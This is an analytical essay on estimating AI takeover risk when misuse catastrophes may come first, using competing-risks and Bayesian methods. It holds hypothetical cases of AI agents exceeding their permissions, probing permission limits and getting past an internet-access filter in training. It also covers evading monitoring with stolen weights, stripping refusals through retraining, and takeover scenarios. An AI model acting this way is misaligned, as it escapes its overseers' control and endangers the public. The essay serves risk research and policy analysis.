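Researchers learn more from semi-competing risks, which Fine, Jiang and Chappell discussed in 2001, because only one of the two events hides the other. A cancer patient who relapses remains under observation until she dies, so a study can record both dates. It can show how many patients die by any date, with or without a relapse, and how much the death rate rises after a relapse, but not when the patients who died without a relapse would have had one. To estimate this, *Regression Analysis based on semi competing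 risks data* assumes a copula for each group of patients and offers checks for choosing the best-fitting model. Such checks can use more data than in ordinary competing risks, since both dates can be observed for patients who relapsed.

If misuse disasters were survivable, forecasters could in principle compare how often takeover happens after a disaster and in worlds without one. Suppose takeover follows in 5 of the 20 misuse worlds (25%) and happens in 10 of the other 80 (12.5%). The misuse worlds could have been fragile already, or the disaster could have weakened their governments. Only prior fragility would raise the risk of takeover in the absence of misuse.

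### AI catastrophes and AI incidents

Most of these methods don't work for existential catastrophes. Covariates and exclusion restrictions help only when researchers observe many cases with different measured characteristics, and human civilisation is a single case that has not yet failed. The 100 worlds can't replace those observations. If a forecaster declares 40 of them fragile and gives them higher hazards, Heckman and Honoré's method will only return the dependence she put in. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to investigate what else had been about to happen. A forecaster can still assume independence or a particular copula, though doing so adds no evidence, because either assumption needs only the counts.

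Smaller AI failures are a more promising source of data, because there are many systems and people survive to record what went wrong. Suppose a study records the first serious incident at each of 10,000 companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In some cases the agent exceeds its permissions, a small-scale counterpart of takeover. In others an employee uses the agent to commit fraud. Either way the company switches the agent off, so nobody sees the incident that would have come second.

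The researchers could record each company's model, the agent's tools and the safeguards in place. They might also look for exclusion restrictions, here safeguards that affect only one of the risks. A filter that blocks fraudulent requests might affect only misuse, but a safeguard that affects only unauthorised actions is harder to find, since tighter permissions also make an agent less useful to a fraudster. A randomised experiment would require no assumption about latent times. If a random half of the companies received a filter that stopped nearly all fraud, their rate of unauthorised actions would directly measure the risk under that intervention.

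Companies can also investigate an agent after switching it off. They may find in its logs that it had been testing the limits of its permissions before the fraud, much as a death certificate may list a second disease. Unlike doctors, they can also restart a copy in isolation and watch what it does next. This evidence is still indirect, because the copy may behave differently in isolation than the agent would have at work.

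Developers' precautions can remove some of this evidence. Suppose an agent gets past a filter on its internet access during a training run. The developer stops the run, then pauses all other work with its most capable models until it has better safeguards. The pause may be sensible, but it means nobody will learn what those models would have done over the following weeks with the old safeguards.

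Developers are most likely to pause the systems that worry them most, just as the maintenance crew removes the worst-looking components, so the systems still running are probably safer than the paused ones. An analyst who assumed independence would then underestimate how often unauthorised actions would occur without pauses. Recording why and when developers paused each system would help, but only if the recorded reasons covered most of what made the systems dangerous.

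Even a good estimate of how incidents are related might not apply to catastrophes. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task may have little in common with a system capable of disempowering humanity, and workplace fraud requires different skills and motives from releasing an engineered plague. A misaligned system that waited until it was powerful enough to succeed would not cause any small incidents beforehand. Thousands of deployments may also provide less evidence than they seem to, because copies of the same model share the same flaws.

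Even if incidents worked exactly like catastrophes, a study within one world couldn't detect dependence that comes from differences between worlds. Weak governments and reckless competition, for example, could make both takeover and misuse more likely, but they affect every company in a world at once. In the example with 40 fragile worlds, the two risks are independent inside each one, so a researcher in one of them would find no relation between the two kinds of incident, however many companies she studied. If she concluded that takeover and misuse were independent across all 100 worlds, she would underestimate the net takeover risk.

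## Treating the estimate as a judgement

The theorem of Cox and Tsiatis concerns data. There are no data on existential catastrophes from AI, so the 10, 20 and 70 worlds are already a forecaster's judgement. It may seem that she can judge the net risk in the same way and ignore the theorem.

The theorem describes how one set of probabilities relates to another, so it holds wherever the probabilities come from. A forecaster who is certain that the chances are 10%, 20% and 70% is in the same position as a statistician with unlimited data. She still has to judge what would have come second in the 20% of worlds where misuse came first.

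The objection is right that she doesn't have to start with first failures. She might reason directly about how AI systems could escape control, much as an engineer can judge from the blueprints how long a component would last. Suppose she concludes that the net risk is 15% for takeover and 22% for misuse. These two numbers don't determine which catastrophe comes first, or even the total risk. To get the total, she still has to judge how far the two risks overlap. It is 37% if no world would have had both catastrophes by the date, and 22% if every world with a takeover would also have had a misuse catastrophe.

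### A probability distribution for q

Bayesian statisticians describe uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, called the prior, and use data to revise it into a posterior. The missing fraction q is an unknown number between 0 and 1, so a forecaster can have a prior for it. If she knows the two cumulative incidences, her overall probability of takeover absent misuse is

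E[N_T] = C_T + E[q] × C_M,

where E[q] is the average of q under her distribution. A Bayesian can therefore always state a net risk. The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulties" for the Bayesian approach, in a passage that Gustafson reproduces in *Concluding Thoughts*.

There are good reasons to treat the estimate as a judgement. A forecaster who thinks 13% is much more plausible than 29% leaves out that belief if she reports only the range from 10% to 30%. Someone weighing a policy's costs against its benefits may also need a single probability.

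Some Bayesians go further and use a definition under which q is identified. The blog post *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) suggests that, in the broadest sense, a Bayesian model is identified if its posterior is proper, meaning that the probabilities add up to 1. Any proper prior on q ensures this. SanMartin and Gonzalez (2010) quote Joseph Kadane's stricter view that "identification is a property of the likelihood function". The likelihood is the probability of the data under each possible value of the unknowns. A record of first failures has the same probability under every value of q, so on Kadane's view q is unidentified for Bayesians too.

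The two definitions allow the same calculations but differ on whether "identified" should mean that the analyst has an answer or that the data could have supplied it. The second meaning is more useful to a government deciding how far to trust a forecast.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but warns that the data are always uninformative about some quantities, so the analyst's distribution for those quantities is the same after seeing the data as before.

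Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both accept that takeover comes first in 10 of the 100 worlds and misuse in 20. Neither thinks these counts have any bearing on q. Ana doubts that many of the worlds lost to misuse were close to a takeover, so her prior for q is a Beta(1, 9) distribution. Ben thinks most of them were, so his is a Beta(6, 4). Beta distributions are a standard choice for an unknown between 0 and 1.

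| Forecaster | Average q | Takeover absent misuse | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 12% | 10.1–15.7% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 22% | 16.9–26.6% |

Their ranges don't overlap. In most Bayesian problems, people with different priors move closer together as they see more data, provided neither has ruled out the truth. But Ana's and Ben's ranges would stay the same after a million more worlds with the same proportions. If the true net risk is 22%, Ana's range will exclude it no matter how much data she collects.

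### How a record can change beliefs about q

A record of first failures can change a forecaster's beliefs about q if she already thought that q was connected to something in the record. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, divides the unknowns into two parts, φ and ψ, where the distribution of the data depends only on φ. The data never change an analyst's beliefs about ψ for any given φ. With unlimited data she learns φ exactly, so she ends up with the distribution for ψ that she would have given at the start if someone had told her the true φ.

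For AI catastrophes, φ is the pattern of first failures and ψ is q. Suppose a third forecaster, Chloe, gives equal probability to two theories. She thinks q is 0.6 if takeover and misuse have the same underlying causes and 0.1 if they have separate causes, so her average is 0.35. She then learns the counts, which she had considered three times as likely under shared causes, and raises her probability for that theory to 75%. Her average q rises to 0.475, and her net risk of takeover is 19.5%.

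Suppose Dev starts with the same two theories and the same average q, but had considered these counts three times as likely under separate causes as under the other theory. His average q falls to 0.225, and his net risk is 14.5%. Chloe and Dev have both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same perfect record, but their estimates have moved in opposite directions. Either theory can reproduce the counts exactly, so which one the record favours depends entirely on how likely each forecaster already thought those counts were under each theory.

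Such opinions can be well founded. The passage in *Concluding Thoughts* makes the general point that when a prior strongly links an unidentified quantity to others, data about the others can be very informative. An epidemiologist who had studied many diseases with shared causes might have good reason to expect a certain pattern of deaths from them. A forecaster of AI catastrophes has no earlier civilisations to study, so would have to defend the link by argument.

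Data can also narrow a Bayesian's beliefs by ruling out values. A forecaster who started with no idea of the net risk of takeover would learn from the counts that it lies between 10% and 30%. Gustafson found that in the unidentified models he and others had studied, the distributions that remained after unlimited data were often narrower than people might have expected. However, the counts exclude only values outside the range, so the shape of the distribution inside it comes from the prior.

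A forecaster can't avoid this by choosing a prior meant to express complete ignorance, because different ways of expressing ignorance give different answers. If she treats every q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the net takeover risk is 20%. Suppose she instead expresses ignorance about the strength of dependence, using a Clayton copula and treating every Kendall's tau from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she also assumes that the misuse hazard is always twice the takeover hazard, the net takeover risk is about 16%. *A Bayesian Look at Nonidentifiability* (Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves, 2013) recommends informative priors over diffuse ones. With an informative prior, the forecaster at least has to say what she believes about q and why.

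### When perfect data make the estimate worse

Neath and Samaniego (1996), in *On bayesian estimation of the multiple decrement function in the competing risks*, used Bayesian methods to estimate the joint distribution of the latent failure times. Their prior was a Dirichlet process, a distribution over distributions built around the analyst's guess at the true one. They found that as the sample grows without limit, the estimate can converge to one that is worse than the one the analyst would have made with no data.

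This can happen even though every observation is accurate, if two errors in the original guess cancel out. Suppose that out of 100 worlds, takeover truly comes first in 10 and misuse in 20, and that q is 25%, so the net takeover risk is 15%. A forecaster guesses that takeover comes first in only 5 worlds and misuse in 20, but that q is 50%. Her net risk is 5% + 0.5 × 20%, which is also 15%. She then uses the record to correct the 5 to 10 but leaves q at 50%, and her estimate rises to 20%. The same thing happens with a Dirichlet process, because the data correct the dates and causes of first failures, while the dates of the failures that would have come second still come from the original guess.

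In a companion paper, *On the distinguished role of the multivariate exponential distribution in Bayesian estimation* (1996), Neath and Samaniego found that data always improve the estimates of both net risks if the true latent times follow a bivariate exponential distribution and the analyst's guess is also bivariate exponential. In this family each cause has a constant net hazard, which nobody has good grounds to assume for takeover.

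Neath and Samaniego still saw value in the Bayesian approach. In 1997 they extended their method to grouped data and applied it to the survival times of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (1997), they examined a simpler problem with two unknown probabilities and concluded that updating tends to improve the estimate. For net risk, however, their results show that a forecaster can't assume more data has improved the estimate.

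Bayesians can avoid the difficulty by instead putting their priors on the probabilities of moving from "alive" to each cause of death, as Del Sole and colleagues do. A record of first failures does inform these probabilities, so two analysts who start with different priors can expect the data to bring their estimates closer together.

### What published estimates measure

Published estimates of AI risk are judgements of this kind, and forecasters rarely state how they count cases in which another catastrophe comes first. Most of the estimates below are several years old and provide little information about the current level of risk, but their wording is the best guide to what forecasters have been estimating.

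Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He broke the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. He gave 65% to the premise that people will be able to build the relevant systems, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to the premise that safe versions will be much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive. The product of those three is about 21%, and the other three reduce it to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

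Read literally, Carlsmith's estimate is a cumulative incidence. He was estimating the chance that a catastrophe "will occur", and no takeover will occur in 2060 if an engineered plague kills everyone in 2050. It is less clear whether he allowed for such a plague when choosing his numbers. Elsewhere in the report, he says people will probably be able to build very capable artificial agents at some point, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". If he had the same proviso in mind when he chose 65%, his estimate is closer to a net risk. He also describes his method as giving a lower bound, but that is because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, not because of how he treats misuse that comes first.

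Aird (2020) recorded the wording of many older estimates in a public database. One comes from *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 as a result of "unaligned AI". The phrase "as a result of" suggests that he was dividing actual catastrophes by cause, which would make his estimate a cumulative incidence too.

Adding up the separate risks is a partial check on whether they are net risks or cumulative incidences, because only net risks can add up to more than the total risk. The separate risks in Ord's book add up to about 19%, and he put the total at about 1 in 6, or 17%. That would fit net risks with a small overlap. But Ord rounded his figures heavily and said that any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so a gap of two percentage points is poor evidence. It is also unclear whether "unaligned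 AI" covers misuse, because his discussion of AI mentions the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems as another threat.

Ord came much closer to estimating the effect of an intervention when he discussed climate change in an interview. He imagined a next century in which climate change was no longer "an issue" and guessed that total existential risk would fall by 0.1% to 1%, which Aird takes to mean percentage points. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by climate change at about 0.1%. The imagined benefit is larger because people now working on climate change could turn to other dangers and international tensions would ease. Removing a cause can therefore reduce total risk by much more than the cause's own share.

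Other entries in the database measure different things again:

- At a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, the median participant gave a 5% chance to human extinction by 2100 as a result of "superintelligent AI".
- In a 2017 survey, AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run impact from high-level machine intelligence. That could include both takeover and misuse.
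- On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2019 was a 1% chance of "zero living humans on planet earth" at the start of 2100. This covers every cause of extinction, but leaves out catastrophes that people survive.
- The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated in 2019 that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. This is a loss of value, so it depends on how bad the failure would be as well as how likely it is. He added that he would give different numbers if someone asked him again.

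The 2023 forum post is easier to classify. Its 6% for loss of control is a cumulative incidence, conditional on people building artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. If the chance of that is 65%, the overall risk is about 4%.

| Estimate | Catastrophe | Value | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | Extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% | Cumulative incidence, perhaps including misuse |
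| 2017 survey | Extremely bad long-run impact of machine intelligence | 5% | Unclear |
| Metaculus, 2019 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | Total for all causes |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 from unaligned AI | 10% | Probably cumulative incidence |
| Ord on climate change | Fall in total risk if climate change were not an issue | 0.1–1 points | Effect of an intervention |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking AI | 5%, later over 10% | Cumulative incidence as worded, possibly net |
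| Forum post, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | Cumulative incidence among futures with AGI |

No estimate in the table is clearly a net risk, and none is conditional on misuse not having happened first. Anyone who quotes one of them as the risk of takeover "absent misuse" is adding an assumption about q.

How much this matters depends on the size of the rival risk. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3%. If that were the only rival, the net risk of takeover could exceed its cumulative incidence by at most 3 percentage points. Carlsmith's estimate changed by more than that in about a year. James Fodor, in a reply to Ord that considered a single route to catastrophe, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, one two-hundredth of Ord's 10%. These forecasters disagree far more about takeover itself than they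 could through any confusion over definitions. The definitions matter more to someone who accepts the forum post's figures, in which the rival risks are as large as the risk from loss of control.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate the probability of extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They instead examine misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways that can interact, and ask what would have to go wrong at each step and which safeguards could stop it. In their view, evidence for one step doesn't support the whole pathway, and blocking one pathway shows little about overall risk until someone has examined the alternative routes and shared weaknesses. That caution is reasonable, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and it will rely on rough probabilities to do so even if nobody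 writes them down.

### Questions that separate the quantities

A better survey would fix the date, define what counts as a catastrophe, and then ask for each quantity separately. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. A permanent human dictatorship built on obedient AI could count as disempowerment without anyone dying, so a survey about extinction would miss it.

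The survey also needs a rule for mixed cases. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might gain influence by empowering dictators or terrorists. If such a system helps a terrorist group to release a plague as part of its own plan, one forecaster may count the result as a takeover and another as a misuse catastrophe. The organisers could count it as a takeover whenever the system was pursuing its own goals and the terrorists would have failed without it. A different rule might work just as well, as long as all the forecasters use the same one.

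With those definitions in place, the following questions would elicit each quantity for takeover:

- Cumulative incidence: "What is the probability that a takeover happens by the end of 2070, with no misuse catastrophe before it?" The survey would ask the same about misuse.
- Conditional probability: "Suppose it is the end of 2070, and all you know is that no misuse catastrophe came first. What is the probability that a takeover has happened?"
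- Missing fraction: "Suppose a misuse catastrophe comes first, before the end of 2070. Now imagine that the attempt had failed by chance, that nobody ever found out about it, and that no later attempt succeeded. What is the probability that a takeover would have happened by the end of 2070?"
- Net risk: "What is the probability of a takeover by the end of 2070 if every attempt at catastrophic misuse were to fail by chance, without anyone noticing?"
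- Risk under an intervention: "Suppose that from 2027 governments allow the most capable models only in guarded laboratories with outside inspectors. What is the probability of a takeover by the end of 2070?"

The question about the missing fraction specifies that the attempt fails unnoticed, because a failed attack that people noticed could change the risk of takeover. If the public learned that someone had nearly released an engineered plague, governments might restrict AI development, and the forecaster would then be estimating the effect of that narrow escape.

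She also has to account for misuse having come first, because a world where someone carried out a catastrophic attack may differ from the average world in ways that also affect takeover. A forecaster might miss this and answer the question about q with her ordinary probability of takeover. Carlsmith warns of a similar mistake with multi-premise arguments, where people find it hard to imagine fully updating on the earlier premises and may therefore treat the premises as less related than they are.

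The date of the misuse catastrophe also matters, because one in 2030 leaves 40 years in which takeover could otherwise have happened, while one in 2069 leaves a single year. It may be easier to ask the forecaster about each period separately. Suppose misuse comes first in 10 worlds before 2050 and in 10 worlds after. If the forecaster gives a q of 40% for the early group and 10% for the late group, takeover would otherwise have happened in 4 + 1 = 5 of the 20 worlds, so q is 25% overall.

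The net risk question is a check on the other answers. If a forecaster answers 10% for takeover first, 20% for misuse first and 25% for q, her answers imply a net risk of 15%. If she answers 25% when asked directly, that implies a q of 75%, so she needs to reconsider at least one answer. This test can reveal a contradiction, but it can't show that a consistent set of answers is right. Nobody can ever score a forecast of q against events, so forecasters can't learn from their mistakes as they can with elections or prices.

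The intervention question is about what would happen if governments adopted the policy, and it does not assume that the policy works. Adding "and suppose it prevents all misuse" could lead to a different error. A forecaster might infer that governments in that world are unusually competent and lower her estimate of takeover for that reason, even though the policy would not make them competent. It is safer to ask her how likely each catastrophe would be under the policy. Her answers will then reflect how much misuse she expects it to prevent.

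Publishing only the net risk would hide the source of any disagreement. Ana and Ben agree completely about first failures and differ only in q, but readers who saw only their estimates of 12% and 22% could think they disagreed about how dangerous AI systems are. If the survey reported the two cumulative incidences and the range of answers for q, readers could see where the forecasters differ and substitute their own q.

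For misuse absent takeover, the question about q′ must also include the reason the takeover failed, because people could still misuse a system that turned out to be obedient but not one that broke down. If forecasters are told only to "suppose the takeover had not happened", each has to choose between these cases, and their answers would not be comparable.

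## Whether takeover and misuse rise together or trade off

To choose a value for q, a forecaster must decide what the worlds lost to misuse were like. Ana, who put q at 0.1, might reason that people can use AI to carry out a catastrophic plan only if it reliably obeys them. Misuse would then happen mostly in worlds where alignment had worked, and few of those worlds would otherwise have had a takeover. Ben, who put q at 0.6, might reply that misuse happens mostly where developers rush and governments fail to restrain them, and that the same carelessness would soon have led to a takeover. Both arguments have supporters and could be partly right.

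### Why misuse may require obedient AI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the conflict between the two risks as a dilemma. Alignment research tries to prevent a takeover by making systems pursue the goals people set for them, but an obedient AGI would give its operators the same power. A would-be dictator needs that obedience, because he can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores his instructions.

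The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that alignment creates a danger of misuse by definition, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree that the definition is enough. They argue that people always align a system with some particular group, and that the danger falls on everyone outside it. If that group included everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would face this danger. Whether alignment makes misuse more likely therefore depends on how developers align systems in practice.

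Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a dictator to depend on. Another might be obedient enough to help with a single attack, which could be all a terrorist needs, and still turn on humanity later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match its operators' goals now, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match when the operators change their minds. Dynamic alignment makes long schemes of misuse easier, while static alignment can turn into misalignment. They leave open which kind current methods produce.

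The dilemma would be weaker if misaligned systems had little reason to seize power. One objection is that extreme power may serve a system's goals hardly better than moderate power, and that seeking it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these downsides might be very small for a vastly superior system, and that a system with an unlimited goal, such as maximising pleasure, would always benefit from more resources. Another objection is that training may produce a collection of habits instead of a single, consistently pursued goal. They answer that an AGI would be able to plan, and that training favours useful habits, which could include seeking power. They concede that systems that rely on habits or have limited goals might be less dangerous even when misaligned, and claim only that the argument for expecting a takeover is credible.

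The trade-off suggests a low q but not necessarily a q of zero. If each world were open to only one of the two catastrophes, q would be zero, but some of the worlds lost to misuse could have had a takeover later. One world can contain many AI systems, and a dictator's system may obey him while another developer's does not. Alignment can also fail later, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the first AGI might be safe but a more powerful successor might not be.

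Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that the risks of takeover and misuse "may even be anti-correlated", because learning that takeover is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more probable. If a forecaster ruled out the worlds where misaligned AI takes over, AI would obey people in a larger share of the remaining worlds. The same paper describes several catastrophic risks from AI as independent, meaning that someone who rejects the argument for one has little reason to reject the others. Even if the arguments are independent in this sense, the latent times of takeover and misuse could still be related, for example because racing brings both forward.

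### Alignment methods that could help a misuser

One method Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine is representation engineering. Researchers identify the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then insert it into the model to strengthen that trait. The same technique can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power.

They also examine methods that train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. The scores guide the training of the original model. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and trains the original model on the comparisons. Constitutional AI uses feedback from an AI model instead of from people.

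Feedback training can make misuse easier, even though developers use it partly to make models refuse dangerous requests. It also teaches models to be helpful, and users can exploit conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness by wording their requests cleverly. A small amount of further training can remove the refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged in 2022 that their method could make it easier to train harmful systems.

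How much a method helps a misuser depends on what access they have to the model. Anyone who can send it requests can try to trick it, but retraining it requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Designers have all of this access, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario. A government could also force designers to cooperate. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can do almost anything the designers can.

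Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AGI determined to resist misuse might defeat anyone who attempted it, but they doubt that developers would reliably produce such a system. Training might make it follow instructions without making it resist harmful ones. Customers also want assistants that do what they ask. Some safety research aims for "corrigible" systems, which let people correct their goals and so also let people give them harmful ones. Making systems less autonomous would reduce the risk of takeover, but such systems could not resist misuse on their own initiative.

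Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research may largely avoid the trade-off. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which would make the system harder to trick without giving anyone a new way to change its goals. But if those goals were bad to begin with, robustness would preserve them. They also see promise in AI control, which looks for ways to use a system safely even if it is trying to subvert its operators. Developers could adapt control methods to prevent misuse by drawing on information about who uses each system and how.

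Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a reasonable case that some alignment methods make misuse easier, but they don't estimate how much easier. They call the matter speculative and acknowledge that they cover only a few methods. A low q also requires alignment to work much better in some worlds than in others. If it worked equally well in all 100 worlds, it could make misuse more likely in all of them, but the worlds lost to misuse would be no safer from takeover than the rest.

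### Causes that raise both risks

Racing between developers is the most plausible shared cause. When developers race, powerful systems can reach criminals before security is adequate, and developers have less time to find out whether those systems are aligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes both effects and explains that a company can release its product sooner by cutting safety tests, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies compete too, but they face strict approval rules and large penalties if their products cause harm. Grey and Segerie thought AI companies faced much weaker constraints.

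In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, racing doubles the speed of development, so safety researchers can study each generation of systems for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Governments also have less time to pass laws and negotiate international agreements, which are hard to speed up. A race also encourages developers to keep their work secret, which makes it harder for the public to hold them to account.

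Weak security could raise both risks too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would stop the most capable states. A thief could retrain a stolen model for an attack, and might also run it without the monitoring its developer relied on to catch misaligned behaviour.

Rapid growth in capability gives both misaligned systems and malicious people more power. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, access to outside systems and weak safeguards as factors in both misalignment and misuse, and autonomy, persistence and strategic skill as factors only in misalignment. Their framework suggests that the two risks are positively related, but it doesn't show how strongly, because they don't estimate how much any factor affects either risk.

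Better governance could reduce both risks, though perhaps not evenly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many social measures, such as outside risk assessments and clear liability for harm, could reduce one risk without increasing the other. This makes them attractive policies, but a measure that affects only one risk does not make the two rise and fall together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists identity checks on customers as a response to intentional harm and investigations of AI incidents as a response to unintentional harm. If two worlds differed only in their identity checks, the one with weaker checks would have more misuse but perhaps no more takeover.

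Some social choices may lower one risk while raising the other. Publishing a powerful model's weights lets more people misuse it, but also lets more independent researchers study alignment. Publication could also reduce another kind of misuse by preventing a few people from monopolising the technology. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the overall effect uncertain.

They also expect social conditions to matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, because no institution could stop a sufficiently powerful misaligned system once it was released. This limits what governance can do at the last moment, but racing and poor regulation could still affect whether anyone releases such a system. The case for shared causes seems stronger than the case for a universal trade-off, because it requires only that some pressures affect both risks, not that the same system be both obedient and misaligned.

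### Three models of the same 100 worlds

The following models all fit the counts of 10, 20 and 70. In these models, takeover is always one third of the total hazard where both risks are present.

| Model | Missing fraction q | Takeover absent misuse | Misuse absent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each world is open to only one risk | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| The two latent times are independent | 6% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
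| 40 reckless worlds carry all the risk | 24% | 14.8% | 24.1% |

The model with 40 reckless worlds has the same arithmetic as the earlier example with 40 fragile worlds. A quarter of them are still intact at the date, and takeover contributes one third of the hazard, so the probability that a reckless world would avoid takeover in the absence of misuse is

0.25^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Takeover would therefore happen in 37% of the 40 reckless worlds, or 14.8 worlds. It came before misuse in 10 of them, and the other 4.8 are among the 20 worlds lost to misuse, so q is 4.8/20, or 24%. The same calculation with misuse's two thirds of the hazard gives 24.1% for misuse if there were no takeover risk.

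If a forecaster didn't know whether her world was reckless, an early misuse catastrophe would be strong evidence that it was, and so that takeover had been a danger too. If she already knew her world was reckless, she would learn nothing more about takeover from the date of the catastrophe, because the two latent times are independent within each reckless world.

The choice of 40 worlds also matters. If the same catastrophes were spread over more worlds, the dependence would be weaker.

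| Worlds that carry the risk | Share of them still intact at the date | Takeover absent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70% | 11.2% |
| 60 | 50% | 12.4% |
| 40 | 25% | 14.8% |
| 35 | 14% | 16.7% |
| 32 | 6% | 19.3% |

With 60 reckless worlds, the estimate is about one percentage point above the figure under independence. It reaches 19.3% when 30 of 32 reckless worlds suffer a catastrophe. Someone who believes in shared causes therefore needs another reason to choose a very high q, such as a belief that a reckless world is almost certain to suffer at least one of the catastrophes, or that a takeover usually follows soon after the date of misuse.

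Shared causes and the trade-off can also operate together. Suppose there are again 40 reckless worlds, but in 15 of the 20 worlds lost to misuse, AI obeyed people so reliably that no takeover could have happened by the date. If each of the other five had a 24% chance of takeover, they would add 1.2 takeovers on average, and the net risk would be 11.2%, the same as under independence. A forecaster who chooses 11.2% because she sees good arguments on both sides is assuming that the opposing effects cancel almost exactly. They might, but being unsure which effect is stronger is no reason to expect them to cancel.

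### One event causing or preventing another

Recklessness makes takeover and misuse more likely to threaten the same possible worlds, even if neither affects the other. This correlation across worlds is separate from the possibility that, within one world, one event causes or prevents a later one.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how smaller harms might accumulate into an existential catastrophe. In its hypothetical 2040 scenario, disinformation, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, and failures spread through AI systems used in health care and communications. Governments can no longer coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Deliberate attacks and unintended failures make each other worse, although none would have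 been existential on its own.

Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can spread much further. That makes a global disaster easier to imagine, but it does not show that survivors could not recover. The scenario is also hard to classify as misuse or takeover, because the attackers used AI deliberately but may not have intended everything that followed, and no misaligned system took control.

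A smaller act of misuse could also lead directly to a takeover. Grey and Segerie note that people could cause misalignment by corrupting a system's training. For example, a saboteur who only wants to embarrass a company might leave it with a system whose goals its developers no longer understand. Chin uses the term "second-order risks" for dangers that arise as unintended consequences of an earlier effect. But a survivable misuse disaster might slow AI development, because misuse can prompt strict regulation, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention.

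Because of these effects, a forecaster's estimate of takeover risk "absent misuse" depends on which misuse is removed. The net risk in the 100 worlds is the risk with only existential misuse catastrophes removed and smaller incidents left as they were. Suppose this risk is 14.8%, and sabotage during training caused the takeover in 4 of the 10 worlds where takeover came first. A policy that prevented this sabotage as well as existential misuse would also prevent those four takeovers, so the risk would be 10.8% if the policy had no other effects on takeover. The correlation across worlds would not reveal this difference, because the record of first failures does not include what caused each takeover.

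An existential misuse catastrophe also prevents any takeover that would have followed it. This is not evidence of a trade-off, because q concerns what would have happened without the misuse.

### Evidence about each mechanism

Developers could test for the trade-off by training versions of the same model with and without a particular alignment method. They could then measure how often each version disobeys its instructions and how much help testers can get from it with harmful tasks. The testers should also be allowed to retrain the models, since a refusal that disappears after brief retraining offers little protection against someone who has stolen the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that papers on alignment methods assess the methods' potential for misuse, and these tests would provide some evidence for that. If a method reduced disobedience but made the model more useful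 to attackers, that would be evidence of a trade-off, although the result might not hold for much more capable systems.

Researchers could study shared causes by comparing developers whose systems are similarly capable but whose safety practices differ. If developers who shorten their tests see more misuse and more unauthorised behaviour by their systems, that would support Ben's view. Comparing incidents before and after a race intensifies would be less convincing, because the systems would also have become more capable. As with other studies within one world, neither comparison could show how often whole worlds are reckless. Evidence about whether governments can enforce safety rules, or whether rival countries keep agreements to slow down, would address that more directly.

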